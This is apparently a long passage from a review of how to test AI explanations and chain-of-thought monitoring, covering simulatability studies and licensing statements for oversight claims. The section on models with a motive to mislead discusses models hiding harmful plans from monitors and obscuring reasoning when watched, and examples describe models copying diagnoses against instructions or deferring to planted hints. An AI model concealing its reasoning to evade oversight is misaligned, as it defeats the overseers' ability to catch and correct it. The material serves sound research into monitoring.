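In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects that when an explanation is right 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. A good average can also hide a dangerous pattern in the errors. Suppose explanations citing retirement help readers predict the heart model's answer for 900 of 1,000 patients. If the other 100 are all people in their sixties who are still working, the explanations fail for that whole group.

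Rudin criticizes simple models that imitate the predictions of complex ones. In her main example, a model predicts whether someone released from prison will be arrested again. The model might use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, an explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match the model's predictions fairly well. That explanation would help someone predict the model's output but would mislead a judge who wants to know whether the model uses race.

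The best reply is that a test can report results for each group as well as the average, and that an unreliable signal is still valuable when mistakes do little harm. Korbak and colleagues note that a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system can generate another response. Rudin could answer that researchers only check the groups they think of. She recommends models simple enough to understand directly, which she argues are often just as accurate on structured data. The hospital could consider this for a heart record with a dozen fields. It is much less realistic for a language model that writes software, so overseers of such a model have to work with imperfect explanations. An average score for those explanations doesn't guarantee anything about the worst case.

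### Models with a motive to mislead

A monitor that works on the heart model, which has nothing to gain by hiding its use of age, may fail on a model pursuing a goal that its developers would forbid. Such a model might have a reason to keep that goal out of its chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues warn that harmful reasoning can take place in the activations while the text looks innocent, and that future models may learn to obscure their reasoning when they know it is being monitored. Training can also weaken monitoring when the model has no motive to hide anything, for example by rewarding shorter reasoning.

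Defenders of monitoring can reply that even a model with a motive to conceal a harmful plan needs memory to carry it out, so if the plan takes many dependent steps, the model still has to write them down in some form. Developers can also test concealment directly by having a team try to make the model evade the monitor.

This reply is convincing for current models and long plans, but Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that some dangerous actions may need little reasoning and that later models may do more of their reasoning internally. They say that monitoring alone is not strong evidence of safety when a task does not require written reasoning. An alarm that quotes a plan to cheat gives an overseer good reason to investigate, whatever the monitor's average score. The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence, especially if the developers have tested the monitor only on models with nothing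 to hide.

### Separate evidence for faithfulness and monitoring

Li and colleagues argue that evidence that a chain of thought is faithful does not show that a monitor can use it, and that a monitor's success does not show that the chain of thought is faithful. They distinguish four properties:

- *Reasoning visibility* means that an observer has access to some form of the reasoning.
- *Mechanistic faithfulness* means that the text reflects the internal computation that produces the output.
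- *Mechanistic localizability* means that researchers can find a small part of the model, such as one direction in its activations, and change the behaviour predictably by altering it.
- *Behavioral monitorability* means that a given kind of monitor detects the target property better than a baseline on new cases.

A coherent chain of thought establishes only that the reasoning is visible, but the survey by Barez and colleagues found that papers often draw stronger claims from it.

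In Li and colleagues' security study, DeepSeek-14B analysed 200 pieces of code for vulnerabilities. Probes on its activations could detect whether its written analysis contained steps such as identifying a vulnerability. A classifier given only the text did about as well, so the probes may have detected only what the model was reading.

The researchers then removed the variation along the direction that the probe had linked to identifying a vulnerability. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they did the same with random directions. This is weak causal evidence relevant to faithfulness, because the difference was of borderline statistical significance and the researchers could compare verdicts in only 36 of the 59 pairs.

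A jury of three OpenAI models then judged whether each analysis was correct, partially correct or incorrect. Although the jurors saw the code, the chain of thought, the final answer and a reference answer, their accuracy was only 0.42, below the 0.53 they would have scored by always answering "correct". They unanimously accepted DeepSeek-14B's false claim that null characters, which mark the end of a string in C, would make a program reserve too little memory. The claim was wrong because the functions that measure and copy the string all stop at the same null character.

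Two human experts given the same material agreed moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.56 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Kappa between the jury and either expert was about 0.15. The material therefore supported better judgments than the jury made, so a developer who blamed the chain of thought would fix the wrong thing. The 0.42 figure does not estimate the jury's accuracy on ordinary cases, because the researchers deliberately overrepresented monitor errors in the test set. A jury drawn from three companies beat the baseline when it only had to separate correct analyses from the rest.

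The authority study applied the planted-hint test to 398 multiple-choice questions, with a Stanford professor endorsing a wrong option. On a history question about Pope Urban II and Jerusalem, DeepSeek-14B switched from the correct answer, pilgrimage, to the professor's answer, the reconstruction of trade routes. The monitor, OpenAI's gpt-5.4, correctly classified all 22 selected cases, including the 11 in which the professor's endorsement had changed the answer.

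A rule that used only the final answer also got all 22 cases right, because every changed case ended in the professor's answer and every other case ended in the correct one. Reading the chain of thought therefore could not have improved accuracy on these cases.

Li and colleagues also tried to locate the professor's influence inside the model with seven activation-patching tests, which measured how much of the correct answer's lead over the professor's answer returned after patching. If the lead was 3 without the professor, −1 with him and 1 after patching, the patch restored (1 + 1)/(3 + 1), or half, of the lost lead. One scan found promising places, but follow-up tests did not confirm them. The influence may be spread across the model, or the methods may have missed it. The monitor's success is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

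### Filling in a licensing statement

Li and colleagues propose that researchers attach a *licensing statement* to any claim about oversight. It records the claim, the evidence, and each link the claim needs between the model's computation, its reasoning, its answer and the monitor's verdict. Researchers mark each link as supported, unsupported or assumed, where "unsupported" can mean that the evidence was inconclusive. The claim is *licensed* if all its links are supported, *not licensed* if any is unsupported, and *conditionally licensed* if at least one is assumed and none is unsupported.

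*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) proposes a similar rule for language models that explain human decisions. Wang would credit a model only with the strongest claim the evidence supports, because a model may predict a choice and write a convincing reason for it without identifying why the person made it.

In their example, Li and colleagues say a university can use the authority monitor to flag answers swayed by a supposed expert, on cases like those tested. This use has little practical value, because the monitor saw the answer key and the answer-only rule did equally well. To support a claim about usefulness, the comparison line should include the same monitor without the chain of thought. The following statement includes that comparison for an invented evaluation of the heart model.

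| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context and aim | The hospital wants to find diagnoses that the model copied from an earlier doctor's note, which its instructions tell it to ignore. |
| Property | Monitorability of copying. A diagnosis counts as copied if it switches in at least eight of ten runs after researchers reverse the verdict in the note. |
| Scope | 200 new records, 100 with copied diagnoses and 100 without. The model's diagnosis matches the note in all 200. |
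| Access tier | Raw chain of thought (Tier II) and final diagnosis. |
| Monitor | One AI model, with a fixed version and prompt, which also sees the patient's record. |
| Comparison | The same monitor without the chain of thought classifies 130 of 200 correctly. |
| Model → chain of thought | Assumed. Altering the model's activations could test this link. |
| Chain of thought → diagnosis | Unsupported. Cutting the reasoning short changed the diagnosis in only 4 of 100 cases. |
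| Chain of thought and diagnosis → monitor | Supported. The monitor classifies 172 of 200 correctly, with 80 of 100 copied diagnoses caught and 8 false alarms. |
| Licensed | Using the monitor to choose diagnoses for a physician to recheck, on similar records. |
| Conditionally licensed | Treating the chain of thought as a record of what the model considered. |
| Not licensed | Telling physicians that the written reasoning produced the diagnosis, or treating every unflagged diagnosis as free of copying. |

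The chain of thought raises the monitor's accuracy from 65% to 86%, so it is useful for this task even though the evaluation has not shown it to be faithful. Every diagnosis matches the note, so the monitor cannot succeed by comparing the two, which is how the answer-only rule succeeded in the authority study.

Half of the test cases involve copying, which would be unusual in practice. If the model copied 20 of every 1,000 diagnoses, a monitor with the same error rates would catch 16 of them and raise about 78 false alarms. Physicians could then recheck 94 diagnoses instead of 1,000, but they would miss the other four copied ones.

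## Testing whether an explanation lets a reader predict the model

Researchers test whether explanations help a reader predict a model's answers by having the reader predict them without an explanation and then with one. They compare both sets of predictions with the model's actual answers.

### The simulation procedure

For the heart model, the test has five steps:

1. The researcher gives the model a record, say that of the 65-year-old man, and saves its answer and its explanation.
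2. The researcher prepares changed inputs, such as the same record with the age set to 45. The result depends heavily on which changes the researcher picks.
3. The reader sees the original record, the model's answer to it and the changed record, and predicts the model's answer to the changed record.
4. The reader predicts again, this time with the explanation as well.
5. The researcher runs the model on the changed record and marks both predictions.

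*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) writes the reader's two predictions as P(x, y, x′) and P(x, y, e, x′), where P is the reader, x is the original input, y is the model's answer, x′ is the changed input and e is the explanation. Only the second includes e, so the difference in accuracy over many cases measures how much the explanation helps the reader predict the model.

The reader gets the model's original answer in both rounds because that answer can reveal a lot by itself. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline in which readers saw only the changed question. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, seemed to write the most helpful explanations in its family when measured against that baseline, but the least helpful when measured against the usual one. It chose the same answer for almost every case in a dataset, so readers could learn most of what they needed from one answer, without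 an explanation.

The reader has to predict the model's answer, even when it is wrong. Suppose a 45-year-old man has heart disease and the model misses it. A physician who predicts "heart disease" has diagnosed him correctly but failed to predict the model's answer. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) therefore instructs AI readers to predict the model's final answer and warns them that the model is sometimes wrong.

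Instructing readers to predict the model may not be enough. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had AI readers predict the labels that text classifiers would choose, such as whether a biography describes a dentist, a physician or a surgeon. Telling the readers to simulate the classifier generally made their predictions worse. Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong. A physician who ignores the explanations and diagnoses everyone correctly will score 90% if the heart model is right in 90 of 100 test cases, but only 50%, no better than chance, if it is right in 50.

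This procedure is one form of *counterfactual simulation*. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested asking readers to find a change to the input that would alter the model's answer. Later researchers have mostly made the change themselves and asked readers to predict the model's answer, which is easier to run and score. In *forward simulation*, the reader predicts the model's answer to an unchanged input. A hospital that wants a general picture of the model could have physicians study some diagnoses with explanations and then predict the model's diagnoses for new patients. Counterfactual simulation is more suitable if the hospital wants to know what a particular diagnosis depended on.

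### Comparing predictions before and after

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran both kinds of test on 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics, collecting 2,166 responses. One neural network classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another used a table of personal details to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

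In the forward test, users studied 16 examples with the model's answers and then predicted its answers to 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the model's answers to the same new inputs again. They could not look at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, users saw an input, its correct label, the model's answer and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's answer to the altered version. They then repeated this with an explanation of the model's answer to the original input.

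Hase and Bansal guarded against several ways of scoring well without understanding the model. Users never saw the explanation for an answer they had to predict, because such an explanation often contains the answer. In the forward test, the model was wrong on half the inputs, and in the counterfactual test, half the alterations changed its answer. Users also had to predict the model's answer in every case. If they could skip cases that an explanation didn't cover, an explanation that applied to very few cases would look better than it was.

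The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for five explanation methods. The text and tabular columns each combine both tests, and the forward and counterfactual columns each combine both kinds of data.

| Method | What users saw | Text | Tabular | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Weights for up to five words or fields, from a simple model that imitates the network near this input | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
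| Anchor | A rule under which the network would very probably give the same answer | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | The most similar known case, with the words or fields that made it similar | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | A series of edits that leads to an input with the opposite answer | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | Material from all four methods | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

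Only the two figures in bold are statistically significant at the 5% level. Before they saw explanations, users averaged about 71% on tabular data and 63% in the counterfactual test. The evidence for LIME (p = 0.014) is stronger than the evidence for the prototype method (p = 0.032). But with 20 comparisons, about one would reach significance by chance even if no method had an effect. The other methods may still help. Most of the margins of error were between 8 and 11 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a 5-point improvement.

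Two film reviews show why an explanation helps in one case and not in another. The network had rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, and the altered version replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and made some smaller changes. It kept "funny" and "moment", to which LIME had given positive weight. Among users who saw LIME or prototype explanations, correct predictions rose from three of six to five of six. The other review called a film "bittersweet", and the altered version called it "teary" and changed two more words. Anchor's rule was the word "bittersweet", so users couldn't apply it to a sentence without that word. Only 7 of 13 users across all the methods correctly predicted that the answer would switch to negative.

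Users also rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on whether it showed them why the system had reached its answer. Composite explanations got some of the highest ratings, averaging 5.1 on tabular data, where they raised users' accuracy by 0.3 points. In the counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal checked whether users were more often right when they had rated the explanation highly. On text, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range on tabular data was almost the same. This doesn't rule out a weak link between ratings and accuracy, but a developer who chose an explanation method by its user ratings would have had no good evidence that it helped anyone predict the model.

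Every user saw the test cases twice, which is a weakness of the design. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but users may also have learned from seeing the cases a second time. A group that repeated the test without explanations would have measured that effect. AI readers avoid the problem if each prediction starts in a new session.

### Correcting for explanations that give away the answer

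*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used forward simulation on the same inputs that the explanations were about. This makes *leakage* a problem, because a reader may be able to work out the model's answer from the explanation alone. For example, "the patient has heart disease because of his symptoms" leaks the diagnosis without giving a useful reason for it.

Good explanations leak too, because a reason usually suggests its conclusion. Hase and colleagues estimate that about 85% of human-written explanations leaked on multiple-choice questions about common sense, and about 97% on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. Discarding every leaking explanation would leave few to test, so they adjusted the score.

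Their reader was T5, a small language model that they had trained to predict the answers. For each item, T5 predicted the answer from the question and the explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Each item scores 1 if T5 was right only with the explanation, −1 if it was right only without it, and 0 if the explanation made no difference.
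2. An item counts as leaking if T5 was right from the explanation alone.
3. LAS₁ is the average score of the leaking items, and LAS₀ is the average score of the others.
4. The *leakage-adjusted simulatability* is LAS = (LAS₀ + LAS₁) / 2.

One of their items was the question "When are people buying products more?" The correct answer was "economic boom", but the human-written explanation was just "being able to use", one of the wrong options. T5 answered correctly without this explanation and incorrectly with it, so the item scored −1.

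Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations leak and improve the reader's accuracy by 0.20 on average, while the other 20 reduce it by 0.05. The plain average gain is (80 × 0.20 − 20 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.15. The leakage-adjusted score weights the two groups equally, which gives (0.20 − 0.05) / 2 = 0.075. Equal weighting keeps the larger leaking group from dominating the score when the other explanations make the reader slightly less accurate.

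Giving both groups equal weight also makes the score less stable when one group is small. A loss of 0.05 over 20 items amounts to one wrong prediction. If the reader had got it right, the plain average would have risen from 0.15 to 0.16, and the adjusted score from 0.075 to 0.10.

Adjusting for leakage changed the ranking of real explanations. On the common-sense questions, T5 predicted 92.3% of the answers of one model that Hase and colleagues trained, using that model's explanations, and 90.1% of human answers using human explanations. The model's explanations had a leakage-adjusted score of −1.3 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, while the human explanations scored 14.7.

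Three of the researchers did the same prediction task as T5 on 600 items to test whether T5 was a fair substitute for a human reader. Their results matched T5's in 78% of cases on whether the explanation leaked the answer, but in only 59% on the item's score. The explanation helped T5 on 159 items and helped the human reader on 50 of those. The person could often predict the answer from the question alone, so a gain for a weak AI reader can exaggerate the benefit to a competent human.

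Hase and colleagues also collected 902 ratings of explanation quality from crowd workers. The ratings did not track the leakage-adjusted score, and the best predictor of a rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. A developer who relied on such ratings would favour explanations that restate the conclusion.

Tests designed to avoid other problems can reintroduce leakage. Poché and colleagues examined a method that replaces category names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0", so that an AI reader predicting the classifier's output cannot simply classify the text itself. They added a dummy explanation that only named the predicted category. It beat every real explanation they tried, even though the reader could learn from it only that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and nothing about how the classifier worked. They recommend including such a dummy in any test with hidden names,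 because an explanation method that cannot beat it may only be helping the reader translate the labels.

In a counterfactual test, the reader already has the model's original answer, so an explanation that repeats it leaks nothing. An explanation may still state the model's answer to the changed input, as in "had he been 45, I would have answered no". If that is true, it is what an overseer wants to know, and penalizing it as leakage would be a mistake.

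### Precision and generality

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, applied counterfactual simulation to explanations that large language models write in their own words. They asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would then expect GPT-4 to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 said it is not. The explanation is factually correct but misleads the reader about GPT-4.

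For each explanation of a yes-or-no answer, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated ten related questions. Three crowd workers then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They had to follow the explanation wherever it was relevant and could use ordinary knowledge to fill gaps. For example, "omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can, but "omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks. The researchers dropped questions to which the explanation implied no answer and computed two scores from the rest:

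- *Precision* is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gives the answer that its explanation implies. If six of the ten questions remain and the model gives the expected answer to five, precision is 5/6, or 83%.
- *Generality* is one minus the average similarity between the remaining questions. "Humans do not eat meat" applies to a wider variety of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork", so it should score higher.

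Some cases remained hard to judge. One explanation compared the average lifespans of monkeys and humans to decide which live longer. Some workers thought it implied an answer about turtles and sharks because it showed a method of comparison. Others thought it didn't, because it gave no lifespans for those animals. Agreement between workers was only moderate on the yes-or-no questions, and lower on a second dataset, in which the model picked the better of two replies to a post. For that dataset, the researchers used GPT-4 as the reader, after checking that it agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other.

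To make sure that precision could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues forced a model to justify answers it had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%. They then scored the models' ordinary explanations:

| Explained model | Explanation | Yes-or-no questions | Choosing a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Chain of thought | 77.3% | 86.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Post-hoc | 76.8% | 85.2% |
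| GPT-4 | Chain of thought | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4 | Post-hoc | 83.9% | 91.5% |

Chen and colleagues expected chains of thought to do better, because the model writes them before its answer, but found no clear difference. Precision was higher when the task was choosing a reply, even though the models were less accurate at it. Chen and colleagues consider the precision figures low, since random guessing would get 50% on a question with two possible answers.

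Workers also rated how plausible the explanations were, based on whether they were factually correct and logically coherent. Chen and colleagues compared the four explanations of each input and found almost no correlation between plausibility and precision, with an average of +0.012 by Pearson's measure and +0.021 by Spearman's. Different workers' plausibility ratings of the same explanations correlated at about +0.38, so noise in the ratings cannot explain a correlation so close to zero. Chen and colleagues conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make them more precise. In this study, Hase and Bansal's, and *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, which tested quite different kinds of explanation, people's opinion of an explanation did not indicate how well it helped a reader predict the model.

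Precision is seriously limited as a measure of usefulness because it has no baseline. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) points out that Chen and colleagues tested readers only with explanations. If readers could already predict GPT-4's answers 84% of the time from its original answer and their own knowledge, an explanation with 84% precision would add nothing. The 2026 study therefore tests readers in two rounds, as Hase and Bansal did, and includes both human and AI readers.

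The test also drops questions that an explanation doesn't imply an answer to, though an overseer may well need predictions for them. On the yes-or-no dataset, the explanations implied an answer to only about 59% of the questions that the two generators produced. Generality doesn't account for the other 41%, because it measures only how varied the remaining questions are, not how many there are. An explanation that covered just two very different questions would score well on generality.

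### Normalizing the gain

Subtracting accuracy without the explanation from accuracy with it gives the *simulatability gain*. This repairs the missing baseline but makes results hard to compare, because a reader who is already right most of the time has little room to improve. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the largest gain possible, which gives the *normalized simulatability gain*:

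NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose a physician correctly predicts 70 of the heart model's 100 answers without explanations and 79 with them. The gain is 9 percentage points, and the NSG is (0.79 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the explanations reduced her errors by 30%. If she had gone from 90 to 99 instead, the gain would still be 9 points, but the NSG would be 0.90. An NSG of 1 means the explanations made every prediction correct, 0 means they made no difference overall, and a negative value means they made predictions worse.

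Dividing by a small number also magnifies chance differences, as Mayne and colleagues warn. One more correct prediction out of 100 raises the NSG by 0.03 when the starting point is 70 correct, but by 0.20 when it is 95. The score has no lower limit, and a fall from 95 to 85 gives an NSG of −2. One easy dataset could therefore dominate an average of NSG values from several datasets. Mayne and colleagues averaged the accuracies before calculating the NSG when they compared models' explanations of themselves with explanations by other models.

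An NSG of 1 may be impossible even with a perfect explanation, because a model can give different answers to the same question. To estimate the effect, the researcher runs the model many times on each changed input and finds its most common answer. A perfect predictor would always choose that answer but would still be wrong whenever the model gave a different one. If the heart model always gives the same diagnosis for 80 patients, and gives its most common diagnosis 65% of the time for the other 20, a perfect predictor can expect 80 + 13 = 93 correct predictions out of 100.

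The physician's highest possible NSG would then be (0.93 − 0.70) / 0.30, or about 0.77. The explanations gave her 9 of the 23 points she could have gained, or 39%, which is better than the plain NSG of 0.30 suggests. Of the remaining 21 points, 14 were lost because of shortcomings in the explanations and 7 because of the model's inconsistency.

Mayne and colleagues calculated this ceiling for two models with almost the same NSG. Qwen3-32B had an NSG of 35.6% and a ceiling of 77.8%, so its explanations reached about 46% of the ceiling. Gemma 3 27B had an NSG of 34.9% and a ceiling of 91.0%, so its explanations reached about 38%. Inconsistency explains part of the shortfall in both models, but much less than half.

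An explanation can disclose that the model is unsure of its answer, so it is slightly too generous to treat inconsistency as something no explanation could address. Mayne and colleagues note that a perfectly faithful model would mention its own uncertainty, but they never saw a model do so. "I could go either way on this patient" would be valuable to a physician deciding whether to order another test. But a test that makes readers name one answer gives them no credit for knowing that the model is undecided. Letting readers give a probability for each answer would fix this.

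A gain is also a net figure. Nine extra correct predictions could mean that the explanations corrected 12 errors and caused 3, or corrected 20 and caused 11. The NSG is 0.30 either way, but in the second scenario the explanations misled the physician about 11 patients whose diagnoses she would otherwise have predicted correctly. The researcher can report both counts without extra work because she already has both predictions for every case.

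### Models that answer in free text

All of these scores depend on predictions being clearly right or wrong. A prediction of "heart disease" or "no heart disease" is easy to mark, but a predicted summary or piece of advice is not, since two good summaries of the same document can have almost no sentences in common. Chen and colleagues suggest showing the reader the model's real output among several fakes and asking which is real. The fakes have to conflict with the explanation. If the explanation is that the model always includes people's names in its summaries, the fake summaries should leave the names out.

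Karvonen and colleagues had AI readers predict whether particular claims about a model's response to a changed prompt would be true. They used prompts on which models had behaved oddly or made mistakes, and compared predictions made with an explanation to predictions made from the transcript alone. For two Qwen models that had not been specially trained to explain themselves, the explanations did not improve predictions for any of the five readers.

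## Choosing the test questions and the reader

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth kept GPT-4's explanations the same and varied the test questions and the reader. The explanations raised one AI reader's accuracy by 22 percentage points on one set of questions but by only 1 point on another. A weaker AI reader gained 22 points on that second set. A simulatability gain therefore means little unless the researcher reports which questions she asked and who answered them.

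### Three faults in test questions

Mayne and colleagues find three faults in the changed inputs that earlier researchers used.

Many tests change only one feature at a time, which can miss how features work together. Suppose the heart model answers "heart disease" whenever a patient has at least two of three risk factors: age over 60, a flat ST segment and high cholesterol. It gives that answer for a man of 65 with a flat ST segment and normal cholesterol, with the explanation that both his age and the ST segment were needed. If the researcher lowers his age or makes the ST segment normal, the answer changes. If she raises his cholesterol, it stays the same. A reader of the explanation would predict all three results correctly. But for a man of 45 with a flat ST segment and high cholesterol, the reader would predict "no heart disease", while the model would answer "heart disease" because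 he has two of the risk factors.

The changes can also be incoherent. When Mayne and colleagues applied Matton and colleagues' method to breast cancer records, it produced a patient in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. In employee records, it produced an executive who earned less than $3,000 a month. A wrong prediction about such a person lowers the explanation's score, even though no overseer will need that prediction.

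Finally, a question can test knowledge that the explanation doesn't supply. In an example that Mayne and colleagues take from Chen and colleagues, a model's explanation is that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the bird weighs 2 grams and the pea 1 gram. The test question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill. The explanation gives the reader the method and the pea's weight, but the reader also has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill.

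Chen and colleagues let readers fill such gaps with their own knowledge, because checking the model's background assumptions for every test question would take too long. As a result, some consistent answers count as failures. For example, a model may explain that omnivores can use chopsticks but answer that pigs cannot, because it wrongly classifies pigs as non-omnivores.

### Using real records

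To avoid these faults, Mayne and colleagues took most of their changed inputs from existing datasets. For a heart patient, they sorted numerical values into bands, such as ages 40 to 50. They looked for other patients whose records differed from the original in at most two features, and skipped the original patient if they found fewer than ten. They built a set from these neighbours by alternating between patients with the same true diagnosis as the original and patients with the other one, and discarded the set if it was still too unbalanced.

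Real neighbours rarely describe impossible patients, and the reader needs little outside knowledge because the records stay close to the original. Allowing two changes can expose the fault in the example with three risk factors. The choice of limit affects the score, though. When Mayne and colleagues let records differ in up to five features, the normalized gain from Qwen3-32B's explanations fell steadily as the number of differences grew.

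This method balances the true diagnoses, but the reader has to predict the model's diagnoses. If the model answers "heart disease" for nearly everyone, its answer will change in few test cases, and a reader can score well by repeating the model's first answer. Hase and Bansal dealt with this by making half of their alterations change the model's answer.

The method also leaves out patients with few close neighbours, and a physician may find the model hardest to predict for these unusual patients. It can't test a factor that the dataset doesn't record, which is why the false explanation about retirement could keep passing. Changing two features can still miss an interaction among three. Only five of the study's seven datasets consist of collected records. The employee data are synthetic, and a program generated the moral dilemmas about self-driving cars.

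Most questions that people ask a language model don't come from a table. Mayne and colleagues tested some that didn't, using handwritten questions about social stereotypes. In one, a professor and a truck driver are raising money for a community center, and the model has to say which of them is incompetent. Another language model wrote the changed versions, with instructions to keep them possible. The normalized gain was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main test. The subject may explain the drop, since scores on the moral dilemmas were similarly low. But the researchers changed both the subject and the way of choosing questions, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

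### Seven ways to change a question

Hong and Roth compared test questions directly. They used StrategyQA, a set of 2,780 yes-or-no questions, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", that take some reasoning to answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions and explained their answers, both in a chain of thought and post hoc. The researchers then produced follow-up questions in seven ways. In three of them, one of the same three models wrote a follow-up freely. The other four used a particular kind of edit:

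- *Changed condition:* GPT-4 adds an if-clause designed to reverse the answer. One example asks whether the top of Mount Fuji would stick out of the Sea of Japan if sea level were 4,000 metres higher.
- *Changed word:* a synonym or a broader term replaces the key term.
- *Changed quantity:* "Do all birds fly?" becomes "Do some birds fly?"
- *Added facts:* the question now includes one or two of the facts needed to answer it.

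Two AI readers predicted the answers, first without the explanations and then with them. On average, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for the weaker reader, gpt-3.5-turbo, and by about 15 for the stronger reader, gpt-4.1. Chains of thought and post-hoc explanations helped about equally. Twenty-eight student volunteers also predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-ups of all seven kinds that were based on 50 of the original questions.

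The table gives the gains from GPT-4's explanations in percentage points. The figures for AI readers average the two types of explanation.

| Follow-up question | Weaker AI reader | Stronger AI reader | People | People's accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | +30 | +20 | −2 | 56% → 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | +32 | +17 | +1 | 46% → 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | +34 | +19 | 0 | 58% → 58% |
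| Changed condition | +30 | +22 | +4 | 36% → 40% |
| Changed word | +35 | +20 | +4 | 76% → 80% |
| Changed quantity | +28 | +22 | +2 | 82% → 84% |
| Added facts | +22 | +1 | +6 | 76% → 82% |

The stronger reader gained almost nothing from the explanations on questions with added facts because it already predicted about 81% of the answers without an explanation, compared with about 60% for the weaker reader. The added facts probably gave it most of the information the explanation would have.

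The kinds of question also differ in how often the model changes its answer. Across the study, it did so on 35% of follow-ups with added facts and 53% of those with a changed condition. A reader who always repeated the model's first answer would score 65% on the first set and 47% on the second without understanding anything. Explanations made the AI readers less likely to repeat the first answer. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, explanations reduced how often they repeated it by 20 to 30 percentage points on questions written by language models, but by at most 15 points on the edited questions.

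Part of the AI readers' gain comes from the scoring. People had to choose yes or no, but the AI readers could decline to predict, and this was scored as a wrong prediction. When the weaker reader used GPT-4's chains of thought on follow-ups that GPT-4 had written, it attempted 91% of the questions, up from 57% without the explanations. Its overall accuracy rose from 48% to 81%, but its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had guessed at random each time it declined, its overall accuracy would have risen from about 69% to 85%, a gain of 16 points instead of 33.

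The explanations helped this reader attempt questions it had previously declined as too uncertain, without lowering its accuracy. But its gain cannot be compared with the gain for people, because they could not decline questions.

### A two-point gain for people

People's overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. Each round had about 700 predictions, 100 of each kind, so this is a net improvement of about 14 correct predictions.

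If different people had taken part in the two rounds, the standard error of the difference would be √(2 × 0.62 × 0.38 / 700), or about 2.6 points. A gain of 2 points would then be well within the range of chance. However, the same people predicted the same answers twice, and a paired design of this kind can detect smaller effects. Only the predictions that went from wrong to right or from right to wrong matter. If *n* predictions changed in this way, the test statistic is about 14/√*n*, and the usual threshold for significance is 1.96:

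- If 50 predictions changed, 32 for the better and 18 for the worse, the statistic is 1.98, and the gain is just significant.
- If 100 changed, 57 for the better and 43 for the worse, it is 1.4. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 16% of the time.

The gain is probably indistinguishable from noise. Hong and Roth report neither how many predictions changed nor a significance test. For the gain to be significant, no more than about 7% of the predictions could have changed between right and wrong, which seems low for people who were only moderately confident in the first round. Even that limit is generous, because the calculation treats 700 predictions by 28 people as independent.

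Even a significant gain would be hard to attribute to the explanations. As in Hase and Bansal's study, all participants answered the questions first without explanations, then again with them. The written guidelines also described the explanation as the model's reasoning "for the follow-up question", but the one on the sample screen was about the original question and ended with the original answer. A participant who took the guidelines literally would have copied that answer.

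Hong and Roth write in the abstract that explanations "consistently improve simulation accuracy for both LLM judges and humans". In the results, however, they call the improvements for people "modest and uneven", and among the limitations they mention that the sample is small for detecting small effects. The more cautious descriptions fit the data better, because people did slightly worse on one kind of question and no better on another.

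The physicians' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5, while their accuracy changed much less. This combination is bad for oversight because a physician who feels sure of what the model will do has less reason to check.

The participants' written reasons show how an explanation can help or mislead. People did well when the follow-up question depended on a criterion the explanation had stated. One explanation mentioned a programme that gives eligible students free or cheap school lunches, and a participant inferred from it that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school. But another participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that the model would call police work dangerous, and gave up a correct prediction. The comparison seemed relevant but did not determine the model's next answer.

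### AI readers as stand-ins for people

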